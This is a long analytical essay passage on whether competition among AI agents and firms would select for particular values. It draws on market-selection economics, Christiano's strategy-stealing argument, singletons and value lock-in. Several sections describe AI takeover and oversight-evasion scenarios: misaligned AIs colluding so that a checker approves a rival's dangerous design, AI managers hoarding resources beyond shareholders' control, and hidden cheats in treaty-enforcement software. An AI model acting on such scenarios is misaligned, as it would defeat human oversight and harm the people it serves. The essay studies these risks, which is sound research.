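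Yudkowsky compares firms to stars. We are more likely to see a star that burns for a long time, but new stars don't inherit whatever made it last. He thinks human designers produce nearly all of a company's complicated features, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

One reader replied that firms copy each other's good ideas without needing offspring, which was Alchian's point about imitation. Another thought this far too optimistic about managers, because W. Edwards Deming and others had spent half a century urging American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control, and few had done it.

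Firms with copyable AI managers would overcome part of Yudkowsky's objection. An owner could install the same AI in a hundred subsidiaries, much like Rainey's daughter companies. If each generation kept 99.9 per cent of what distinguished its parent, about 90 per cent would remain after 100 generations. New firms could also appear much more often, because a subsidiary without staff needs little more than paperwork and computing power.

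According to Yudkowsky, selection needs more than faithful copying to build complex adaptations. The copies must also differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce. The link between a trait and reproduction must persist, a large part of the population must be newly born, and all of this must continue for many generations.

Selection among AI firms could be weak if the firms differ too little. Yudkowsky says that nanodevices with exactly copied instructions would hardly evolve, because the covariance in the Price equation shrinks as the differences between them shrink. If all firms rented the same model, selection could change only their prompts, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market of AI agents. Selection would also have no steady direction if the market rewarded caution one year and boldness the next.

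But the list is for complex adaptations, and selection needs much less to change how common existing values are. A reader of the essay gave the example of self-replicating robots with a circuit that stops them from copying themselves. If the circuit fails in one robot, its descendants can take over in a single step of selection, without evolving anything complicated. Similarly, suppose AI owners who reinvest everything hold 1 per cent of an industry's capital, and their firms grow 3 per cent faster each year than the rest. They would hold half the capital after about 155 years, even if nobody founded a new firm. Yudkowsky seems right that competition between companies will not produce elaborate new motives, but this is little reason to expect the existing ones to stay as common as they are.

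### Selection among investors

Economists who study investors do not model reproduction. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis", study how trade moves wealth between people with different beliefs and preferences. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they acknowledge that their models have no clear counterpart to genetic inheritance. Selection can still occur, because an investor can go from owning 1 per cent of the world's wealth to owning most of it without leaving an heir.

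Blume and Easley (1992) found only partial support for the assumption, held by many economists, that investors with accurate beliefs would end up with the money. If all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth win. If nobody follows that rule, investors who predict badly can beat those who predict well. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, obtained a stronger result for investors who also choose how much to save. If some of them have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive.

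*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of economies that meet two conditions. First, markets are *complete*, meaning people can bet on or insure against every possible event separately. Second, total wealth is *bounded*, meaning the amount available to consume in each period stays between fixed limits. In such an economy, an investor's survival depends only on its patience and beliefs.

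A bet on a fair coin between two equally rich investors shows why beliefs matter. One investor thinks heads has a 50 per cent chance, and the other thinks 60 per cent. Each divides its money between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs, which is the best plan for someone who values money logarithmically. A claim that pays 1 on heads then costs 0.55, and a claim that pays 1 on tails costs 0.45. On the first toss, heads multiplies the accurate investor's wealth by 0.91 and the other's by 1.09, while tails multiplies them by 1.11 and 0.89. After one head and one tail, the accurate investor has gained about 4 per cent on its rival. After 100 of each, it is about 59 times as rich.

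Patience enters through the *discount factor*, β, which is the value of a benefit in the next period as a fraction of its value now. Someone with a β of 0.96 would give up 0.96 units of satisfaction today for one unit a year later. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

s = log β − Σ p log(p/q)

- p is the true probability of an event, and q is the probability the investor gives it.
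- The sum runs over all the events that could happen next. It is the *relative entropy*, a measure of error that is zero if the beliefs are exactly right.
- The logarithms are natural ones.

If an investor's index is lower than another investor's, its consumption eventually falls towards zero. Suppose one investor has a β of 0.96 and true beliefs, which gives it an index of −0.041. A more patient rival has a β of 0.97 and an error of 0.02, about the error of believing that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The rival's index is −0.030 − 0.02, or −0.050, so its consumption falls towards zero, though slowly. If both value consumption logarithmically and start with equal consumption, the accurate investor typically consumes 2.6 times as much as its rival after 100 periods and about 124 times as much after 500.

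The result would reverse if the mistaken investor were slightly more patient. With a β of 0.98, that investor would have an index of −0.040 and would drive out the accurate one. Market prices would then come to reflect the wrong probabilities.

Attitude to risk does not appear in the index, even though cautious and bold investors hold different portfolios. In a complete market, two investors trade until the ratio between their *marginal utilities*, the satisfaction each would get from a little more consumption, depends only on their patience, their beliefs and what each began with. If one investor is less patient or less accurate, its marginal utility keeps growing relative to the other's. The other investor, the winner, cannot consume more than the total available, so its marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The loser's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only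 if its consumption shrinks to almost nothing. Dislike of risk affects how fast the loser's consumption shrinks, but not which investor loses.

### Converging beliefs and free values

Blume and Easley write about investors in general, not AI, so any lesson for AI values is an inference. Still, their result looks a lot like Yudkowsky's asymmetry. Competition removes people with false beliefs, much as training removes false beliefs from a model, but what people want mostly doesn't affect whether they survive. The index doesn't depend on what an owner does with the goods it consumes. If a paperclip maker and a philanthropist are equally patient, have the same beliefs and value consumption logarithmically, the ratio of their wealth never changes.

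Blume and Easley remark, much as Mallen and Shlegeris later did about training, that preferences affect selection only through the behaviour they lead to.

The parallel is imperfect because patience is itself a value. Discounting the future heavily isn't a mistake that more evidence would correct, yet the market still removes investors who do it. Suppose people have a discount factor (β) of 0.96 and an AI investor has one of 0.99, and both have true beliefs and value consumption logarithmically. After 100 years, people's consumption relative to the AI's is less than 5 per cent of what it was at the start. The AI gets ahead by spending a smaller share of its wealth each year, without cheating or attacking anyone.

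As with the patient paperclip maker, competition selects for patience and is indifferent to what an investor is patient for.

### When other preferences matter

Real markets do not allow people to bet on everything. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset and two buyers. One knows the asset will double in value each period, and the other believes it will triple. The optimist saves more because it expects a higher return, and the extra saving makes it richer even though its belief is wrong. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2 per cent over ten periods.

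The accurate buyer loses because it has no way to bet against the optimist. In a more complicated version of the example, an additional asset allows such bets, and the optimist vanishes instead. The original case may be closer to the AI industry, where it is hard to bet against a private company's forecasts. An AI owner that was overconfident about its own projects could outgrow a more realistic one simply by reinvesting more.

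In the usual models, only the most accurate investor survives, so prices lose the benefit of averaging opposite errors. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that different beliefs, including false ones, can persist if some investors partly adopt the market's view without fully working out what it implies, and that prices can then be more accurate than any single investor.

Growth matters more for the argument about values. If total wealth keeps growing, survival also depends on how quickly an investor tires of extra consumption. Economists often describe this with the utility function c^δ/δ, where c is consumption and δ (delta) is less than 1. If δ is close to 1, each extra unit is worth almost as much as the one before. If δ is negative, extra units quickly lose their appeal, and in between, as δ approaches 0, the investor values consumption logarithmically. Blume and Easley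 show that in a growing economy the survival index becomes

s + δg

where s is the old index and g is the growth rate. Suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a period. The mistaken investor with an index of −0.050 gains 0.015 if its δ is 0.5, which brings it to −0.035. The accurate investor stays at −0.041 if it values consumption logarithmically, so this time the accurate investor vanishes. Blume and Easley warn against calling δ an attitude to risk here, because the same thing happens in an economy with no risk at all. What counts is how willing someone is to wait for a richer future before consuming.

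This seems important for AI, though Blume and Easley do not draw the connection. An AI that values the billionth paperclip as much as the first has a δ close to 1, as does a philanthropist who considers every additional happy life equally valuable. A person who wants a comfortable life has a much lower δ, since a second house adds less than the first. With 3 per cent growth, raising δ from −1 to nearly 1 adds almost 0.06 to the index, as much as raising β from 0.94 to nearly 1. Growth therefore favours goals that can absorb unlimited resources, including some good ones.

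### What it costs to act on values

Owners usually spend some of their gains before the competition ends. The paperclip maker that spent a twentieth of its gains fell behind for this reason, but at more ordinary growth rates the loss takes a long time to matter. If one owner's capital grows by 10 per cent a year and another's grows by 9.5 per cent because it spends a twentieth of its gains on hospitals, the ratio of the second owner's capital to the first's falls to 63 per cent of its starting value after 100 years and to 1 per cent after 1,000.

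Whether this refutes the claim that values are free depends on how long the competition lasts. The hospital-builder is still a major owner after a century, and its capital has grown about 8,700-fold. After a thousand years, it has almost no influence relative to its rival, though it would be enormously rich by today's standards.

Relative wealth matters if the two owners compete for something that growth does not increase, such as land or political power, or if the richer owner can take the other's property by force. Otherwise the hospital-builder can keep building hospitals. An owner that spends half its gains falls further behind. It grows by 5 per cent a year, and within a century its relative wealth falls to about 1 per cent of its starting level.

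Paying out profits to shareholders can ruin even a well-run company. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so it eventually has a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Firms that keep more of their profits have some chance of lasting forever. If investors continue to finance some of those firms, nearly all old firms will eventually be ones that did not maximise value for their owners.

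This suggests that selection may favour AI-run companies that hoard resources. An AI manager that valued its company's survival and gave little weight to its shareholders' interests might outlast one that served them perfectly. Shareholders could dismiss such a manager only if they still controlled the company.

### Growing first and spending later

The hospital-builder falls behind because it spends early. Shulman has argued that it could avoid nearly all of this disadvantage by waiting to spend. His argument is about the settlement of space, where competition might last for billions of years and where Bostrom and others have feared it would leave no worthwhile lives.

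Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin to spread through an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other wants only to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The first civilisation can program its probes to expand as fast as they can until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy people.

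The disadvantage of this plan is that the probe must carry extra instructions. A probe already needs a huge amount of information for navigation and manufacturing, so Shulman supposes that the instructions add about a billionth to it. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, the probe might slow down by a trillionth. By the time its rivals had travelled ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind them. That is far less than the differences due to luck, such as the positions of the stars or which probes hit a meteorite.

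In an endless universe, even a trillionth would eventually decide the outcome, just as half a percentage point of growth did after 1,000 years. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends. Shulman also expects the probes to keep their goals during the journey, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, which animals cannot do with their genes.

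The plan requires a lot of self-control. Rivals may burn whole solar systems as fuel for a slight gain in speed, which the economist Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. The civilisation that wants happy people has to do the same for as long as the gain is worth it. Shulman thinks the civilisation could stop well before the end, since speed is worth less when few unclaimed stars remain. He adds that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient person.

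A harder objection is that the winners may have to defend what they have claimed. If defence takes everything a star system can supply, competition still leaves nothing for happy lives. Shulman answers that stars are far apart, and that settlers who feared an attack could at least use their resources quickly. This is fairly persuasive for space, but much less so for companies on one planet, where a rival can sue, undercut or attack at short notice.

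Shulman's reply fits well with Blume and Easley's results. An altruist who plans to wait ten billion years has a discount factor δ of almost 1. In Blume and Easley's model, such an investor loses only to an equally patient one with better beliefs or, if the economy is growing, to one with a higher δ. But like the patient welfare agent, the altruist does nothing for people alive today.

### Copying a rival's strategy

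In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument about people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with theirs. He assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally powerful group of people could do something similar and gain about as much. He adds that their influence should be flexible, so that they can decide later what to use it for.

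The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's version uses the same idea that a good plan is available to everyone, but it doesn't prove a similar result, because people and AI systems are not in symmetrical positions.

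Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth and people own the rest. If people divide their wealth into 99 equal funds and manage each as well as the AI manages its own, their share will stay at 99 per cent. The AI's odd goals give it no advantage, so instrumental convergence favours people here.

Christiano notes several ways the assumption can fail. The most obvious is that nobody may know how to build AI managers that are loyal to people. In that case, the funds will grow, but people will not be able to get the money back. An unaligned AI that works for itself does not have this problem.

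Many people also care little about the distant future. Christiano suggests counting only the part of their wealth that they would devote to it, which gives an unaligned AI that cares only about the distant future a "one-time advantage". If people in the example put half their wealth into long-term funds, the AI's share of all such funds rises from 1 per cent to about 2. If they put in only a hundredth, its share rises to about half. Wei Dai objected in a reply that people could lose much of what the future might hold even if such a loss happened only once, especially if they would have wanted to save more after further thought.

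The advantage also stays limited to a single loss only if people then leave the funds alone. If every generation draws on them a little, people are in the same position as the hospital-builder and fall further behind each year. Blume and Easley's index would then predict that people's share goes to zero over time.

Christiano is particularly worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This does more damage than staying out of the competition, since it adds to a rival's resources. He also expects that some people will not try to make AI share their goals even if they know how, and that whatever values result from their other projects will gain influence.

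Dai saw a deeper problem in Christiano's hope for AI that stays under its user's control. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes also goes along with the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI is free to exploit those mistakes. People may also fail to copy a strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions less specific than "start a car company", more like telling the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. An AI could follow that instruction with a strategy as good as any rival's, but a user who did not understand the strategy would have to take the AI's word that they were still in control.

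## What would bring selection among AI agents to an end

The effect of selection on values depends on how long selection lasts. An agent that spends some of its wealth on building hospitals, and so grows more slowly than others, can still be a major owner after a century but own almost nothing after a thousand years. Selection continues only while agents differ in ways that affect how fast they spread, and while nothing stops the faster ones from displacing the others. Animals can do little about either condition. AI agents might be able to end both, because they can copy themselves exactly and perhaps make agreements that animals cannot.

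### Copying goals without errors

New variants in nature come partly from copying errors, which computers can correct. Suppose an agent stores its goal as a string of binary digits, and each digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption each year. The agent keeps three copies. Once a year it compares them and resets every digit to the value that at least two copies share. This majority vote goes wrong only if two or three copies of the same digit fail in the same year. With p as the chance that one copy fails, the probability is

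3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about 3 in a million. A goal a million digits long would still pick up around three errors a year, but with nine copies the agent could expect one error in about eight million years.

The agent has to compare its three copies regularly. If it repairs them every year, a digit has a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong after 1,000 years. If it waits 1,000 years before comparing them, each copy of the digit has a 63 per cent chance of being damaged, and there is a 69 per cent chance that at least two of the three are. Voting also can't correct an error that reaches every copy at once, such as one from a faulty update.

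Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve even a very detailed set of values, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or more. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

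A working agent learns, and learning may change its goals even if it began as a perfect copy of the original. The proposed remedy is to store the original in several places and reload it from time to time to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. But the original would have to judge successors that knew far more than it did, and they might have learned to satisfy it without sharing its goals.

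An agent would usually want to protect its goals from change because a future self with the same goals will do more to achieve them. This is true whether the goal is to make paperclips or to improve human welfare, but only if the agent cares about the future. An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to protect its goals from later updates. An agent that suspects its moral views are mistaken may also want to let them change, although it could preserve a method for revising its values instead of the values themselves.

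Exact copying does not stop selection among the variants that already exist. In the Price equation, it sets the copying part to zero but does not change the covariance. Suppose one agent in a million reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a round, while the rest grow by 19 per cent. With perfect copying, the reinvesting agents make up half the population after about 1,650 rounds. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that preventing mutations would likewise achieve nothing if people could become software, because some people who would then copy themselves as much as possible are already in the population. Selection would stop only when the remaining variants were equally fit, as the patient paperclip and welfare agents are.

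New designs would restart selection among AI agents. Bostrom thinks engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. But agents that exchange parts of their minds, add new abilities or learn may develop traits that nobody planned. He doubts anyone could prevent this without banning experiments and stopping social change. An agent that refused all improvements would also fall behind those that accepted them, unless somebody held the others back.

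### A single controller

A *singleton* could end selection among AI agents. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went unnoticed.

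A singleton can decide what competition among its inhabitants rewards, replacing natural selection with artificial selection without abolishing the competition. Suppose some agents grow by 20 per cent a round, while others grow by 19 per cent because they spend 5 per cent of their gains on art. A 5 per cent tax on the first group's gains would reduce its growth to 19 per cent, so the second group would keep its share of the total.

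A single country could introduce the same tax, but if it spent the revenue on anything other than growth, it would fall further behind an untaxed neighbour every round. For this reason Bostrom believes that only a singleton can control evolution. If a lesser power tries, selection will "simply reemerge at a higher level", between powers instead of between agents. He adds that a power that foresees this might give up its art, so competition could change behaviour before it had eliminated anyone.

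A dominant power would also have to stay in control. MacAskill describes one that writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and designs all police and military AI to obey it. The enforcers would also look for attempts to build disloyal AI. Any gap in this control would favour the AI that evaded it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Competition could also continue inside a singleton. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* compares states to organisms and people to their cells, but notes that people within a state still compete in markets and politics, and the winners influence what the state does. Even inside a brain, neurons may compete to form connections. A singleton with many departments might therefore change its policies as the departments best at winning budgets grew. This seems less likely if every department runs on copies of one AI with the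 same goals, though the copies could still develop differently as they learn.

Distance is a greater obstacle. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens are within reach. If a colony is 100 light-years away, a report from it takes a century to arrive and the reply takes another. Agents there that revised themselves daily would go through about 73,000 revisions before the reply arrived, and a few hundred can be enough for a slightly fitter variant to take over. The controller would have to send enforcers with the colonists and rely on error correction to keep the enforcers loyal.

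Even a very long-lived government might last for only a small part of the future. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government could last a million years and then split into competing states, leaving nearly all of Earth's habitable future to unguided evolution. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to an earlier book by MacAskill, Robin Hanson says that any power dominating Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, nothing is fixed forever, but values that held for a billion years would still matter enormously.

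### Many agents acting as one

A singleton might form without any agent conquering the others. Yudkowsky claims in "AGI Ruin" that a group of sufficiently clever AIs "can probably behave as a single agent", so people could not rely on playing one off against another. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check designs by an AI that secretly wants staples. The staple AI can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its dangerous design. If the paperclip AI can verify that commitment, both do better by cooperating than by exposing each other.

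Such a deal would end selection between the two values, because each AI would keep its half whether or not it would have won a fight. But the deal would not protect anyone outside it. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and not with humanity.

The example depends on AIs being able to verify each other's goals. Assadi doubts this will be as easy as Yudkowsky supposes, because future systems may resemble today's neural networks and understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains. An AI that cannot read its own goals can hardly prove them to a rival. It could perhaps redesign itself to be easier to read, and the gains from cooperation would be a strong reason to do so. But better technology might help deception just as much as transparency, and nobody has good evidence about which it will help more.

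### Agreements among several powers

Powers that remain separate can still agree not to compete in certain ways. Suppose two states, or two AIs, dispute 100 units of resources and agree that the stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, fighting would give the stronger side 48 units on average and the weaker side 32. Both would do better by dividing the resources 60 to 40 without a war.

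Bargains of this kind would preserve the weaker side's values, which a war might eliminate. They would also give more to the stronger side, so values that help agents win contests would gain some influence even without one.

Assadi draws on work in political science to explain why rational parties may still fail to agree. They may have different information about who would win, and revealing it can put them at a disadvantage. For example, a country cannot easily prove that its nuclear submarines would survive an attack without giving away where they are. The parties may also be unable to commit to an agreement. Once the stronger side has its 60 units, it is even stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

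One possible remedy is for each side to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is the "treaty bot", a machine that the parties design together to enforce the terms. MacAskill thinks that an AGI could enforce a treaty indefinitely if each country could verify that the other's military and police AIs were all built to obey it.

Joint engineering carries its own risks. Human programmers can hide a trick in a short program, and an AI may be able to hide a better one in a treaty bot. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a nuclear inspection that looked honest but cheated. The winning program passed ordinary checks, yet could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, which could have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

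An agreement stops selection only on the terms it covers. Two companies that agreed not to let their agents copy themselves would still compete on price, and agents that were cheaper to run would still spread. An agreement also binds only those who sign it. If its members owned 99 per cent of the world's computers and expanded by 10 per cent a year, an outsider that started with the other 1 per cent, ignored the rules and expanded by 15 per cent a year would own half after about 103 years. The members could prevent this by refusing to trade with the outsider. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that once enough agents have adopted it, everyone else has reason to join. If the code became universal and detailed enough, he would call the result a singleton too.

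### When nobody can take from anybody else

Competition might also matter much less if defence became much easier than attack. Before ships could cross oceans easily, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life while farmers displaced those on the continents. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as an example. An equally secure agent could use its resources for whatever it valued, however fast its rivals grew.

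MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be secure in this sense, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move resources across light-years, probably in full view, and would know only where its targets had been years before. The defender could surround its system with dust, which is extremely destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light.

This protects resources that somebody already owns. It doesn't stop a race for unclaimed ones, and it makes that race more important, since the winners can keep what they take. MacAskill also notes that fixed borders would not by themselves fix values, because ideas could still spread between star systems. A persona or an argument that was good at persuading others might become more common across the galaxy. Error correction protects an agent from random damage but doesn't stop it from being persuaded.

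Assadi thinks world government, strong coordination between powers, and a strong defensive advantage are the three ways to avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. If all three are absent, he thinks such a future is hard to avoid. As an illustration, someone who gives each of the three a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. His point is that ruling out such a future takes a lot of confidence in at least one of the three.

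### Whether early values wash out

If competition continues long enough, the values AI systems start with may hardly matter. People who study the long-term future call this *washing out*, meaning that after some date an action no longer makes a predictable difference. MacAskill argues against it. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but eventually stops with the ball in one slot.

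He says competition between people, companies, countries and ideologies, which is one cause of change, could end if power becomes concentrated or borders become impossible to move. Death is another cause, because the generations that replace the old have always held somewhat different values, but digital minds need not die. Inventions would also stop upsetting the existing order once there was little left to invent.

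The result would be *lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature need not stay constant. Values could be locked in even as governments changed, as long as no powerful agent was likely to adopt values from outside a narrow set.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could start with a short period of security. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the government is more likely to survive each period than the one before. If its chance stays at 90 per cent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which last 10,230 years in total. But if the risk of losing power starts at 10 per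 cent and halves each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on whether the risk would keep shrinking. Past governments offer little evidence that it would, although none had AI that could copy itself exactly.

MacAskill is fairly moderate about how much will be settled soon. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

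If selection stops early, the values that survive will be whichever ones exist at the time. Any of the mechanisms that could stop it, such as a majority vote, would preserve bad values as accurately as good ones, whether they came from competition or from accidents of training. Assadi argues that competition may already have changed what agents want by the time anyone can stop it, so even a deliberate choice about the future would reflect its influence.

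The share left to wasteful agents therefore depends heavily on when selection ends. Take the earlier population of 10,000 agents, in which 9,000 waste their resources and the patient paperclip agents outnumber the patient welfare agents by 890 to 100. Suppose the wasteful agents grow by 10 per cent a round and the others by 20 per cent. If an agreement freezes everyone's share after 10 rounds, the wasteful agents still hold 79 per cent of the total, compared with about 10 per cent after 50 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 100. The paperclip group is 8.9 times as large as the welfare group whenever the freeze comes, as it was at the start.

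## Whether selected values would be worse than arbitrary ones

We can compare values shaped by competition with values left by accidents of training by imagining two futures. In the first, a single AI takes control of the world soon after training, with terminal values that nobody intended. In the second, many AIs compete for so long that the ones in control are there because of their fitness. The single AI would probably want resources too, because of instrumental convergence, so the comparison depends on what selection adds to the existing danger.

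### A population that starts out 90 per cent aligned

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are *aligned*, meaning that they want what is good for people for its own sake. The other 100 want other things, and all 1,000 start with equal resources. If both groups are equally fit, only drift changes their shares. One group may eventually end up with everything, but the aligned group has a 90 per cent chance of being that group, so its expected share stays at 90 per cent.

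Alignment might also affect growth. If aligned agents refuse profitable deals that would hurt people, they might grow by 19 per cent a round while the others grow by 20 per cent. Or customers and courts might reward good conduct so well that the aligned agents have the higher rate. These are the aligned agents' shares of all resources:

| | Start | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
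| **Equal fitness (average)** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Alignment slows growth** | 90% | 80% | 0.2% |
| **Alignment speeds growth** | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Hendrycks expects something like the middle row. He warns that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. In the example, the aligned agents lose their majority after 263 rounds. Accurate rewards of the kind Lo and Zhao describe might produce the result in the bottom row, so selected values can be better or worse than arbitrary ones.

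Selection can do less harm relative to drift when few agents start out aligned. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents are aligned, drift leaves their share at 1 per cent on average, so competition can lower it by at most 1 percentage point. People who expect developers to fail at alignment therefore have less reason to fear selection than people who expect them mostly to succeed.

### What selection adds to instrumental convergence

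An AI with accidental values might have a goal that it can finish. For example, an AI that wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay once would need some computers, and perhaps some guards to prevent interruptions, but it would have little use for more resources than that. Nobody knows what fraction of the AIs that training could produce would have goals like this. If it were a fifth, a future shaped by accidental values would have a one in five chance of leaving people with most of the world.

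Competition almost eliminates the chance that agents content with limited resources will end up controlling most of them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 competitors stop growing once they reach ten times their original size, while the others keep growing by 20 per cent a round. After 50 rounds, the 200 hold about 0.03 per cent of all resources. Blume and Easley's model of a growing economy also favours investors who always want more. However, an agent with a limited goal, such as counting grains of sand, might keep expanding as a precaution. Selected and arbitrary values would then lead to more similar futures than these numbers suggest.

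Selection also works on agents that are too simple to plan, whereas instrumental convergence applies only to agents that can work out which means would serve their ends. Suppose two versions of a subscription assistant differ only in how they answer customers who want to cancel, and neither has the goal of keeping customers. One loses 5 per cent of its customers a month. The other happens to use more confusing wording and loses 4 per cent. After two years, the first has kept 29 per cent of its customers and the second 38 per cent.

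Hendrycks gives the grimmer example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, a quarter of cub deaths are infanticides. A gene that made a lion care for every cub would spread more slowly than competing genes. Selection might likewise make AI systems harmful long before they could plan a takeover. People would presumably also find them easier to switch off at that stage.

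During a long competition, agents may also forget what they were saving for and come to value saving for its own sake, as Mallen and Shlegeris's schemers might. This matters a great deal to people if the agent used to want human welfare, but hardly at all if it wanted paperclips. Suppose the 900 aligned agents are patient enough to grow as fast as everyone else, but in each round one in 1,000 of those still aligned forgets its purpose. After 1,000 rounds, aligned agents have fallen from 90 to 33 per cent of the population.

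That fall belongs to the copying part of the Price equation, not the selection part, because the forgetful agents are no fitter than the rest. Bostrom points out that a loss of this kind can be harmless if at least as many agents change in the other direction, but it is hard to see why agents that want only to grow would start to care about people again.

### What counts in favour of selected values

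Hendrycks thinks we can predict some traits of future AIs from the pressures on them without knowing how engineers will build them, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. For example, he expects many lines of AI to become useful to their users, or at least to appear useful. A government that knows what AIs will be like can prepare laws and fines for them. But instrumental convergence already predicts that most capable AIs will respond to the threat of losing resources, and neither it nor natural selection predicts what the winning AIs will do with their resources.

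Accidental values could also be worse for people than indifference. An AI that learned from human approval might come to want something that only resembles approval, such as smiling faces, and keep people alive in whatever condition produced it. If this used up resources, competition would work against it, just as it works against kindness. This is a serious point in favour of selection for anyone who fears a world full of suffering more than an empty one. However, selection protects people only from cruelty that puts an agent at a disadvantage, and cruelty can also be an advantage, as it is for the lions.

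Survivors of a long competition may have learned to trade, and Alger and Weibull's work suggests that some would be partly moral, at least towards their own kind. Bostrom adds that agents with no inner life could still be useful to agents that have one. Robots that own property and feel nothing might reduce everyone else's share of the world's wealth while increasing the total. If the aligned agents' share fell from 90 to 45 per cent but total wealth grew tenfold, they would be five times as wealthy.

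### Worlds with nobody to enjoy them

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, first published in 2004, Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate everything people care about even as civilisation became more complex and intelligent. He describes two ways this might happen after people learn to copy human minds onto computers.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, copied minds hire specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. A mind that can hire a program for arithmetic no longer needs to know arithmetic itself. Later it can hire programs for language, and finally one that studies its goals and runs its affairs. Minds that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy might consist of programs that serve other programs, with no conscious mind anywhere. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He wouldn't object to machines replacing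 biological humans if the machines were conscious and their lives went well.

In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, friendship and jokes because the tendencies behind them once helped our ancestors reproduce, or at least did not hinder them. A copied mind might do better in the new economy without these tendencies.

Copying makes leisure harder to afford. Copied minds could double in number within days, and even settlers spreading through space at the speed of light would not find new resources fast enough to keep up with exponential growth for long. If the number of minds doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, income per mind would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level within a year. Long before then, a mind that spent a tenth of its income on music might be unable to pay for the computer it ran on.

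Bostrom considers whether showing off might preserve some of what we value. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can bear the burden, and art or humour might work in a similar way for an AI. He is doubtful, because most such displays in nature are for finding mates, which copied minds don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also verify its quality with less effort. And some displays just waste resources, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed to destroy their own property.

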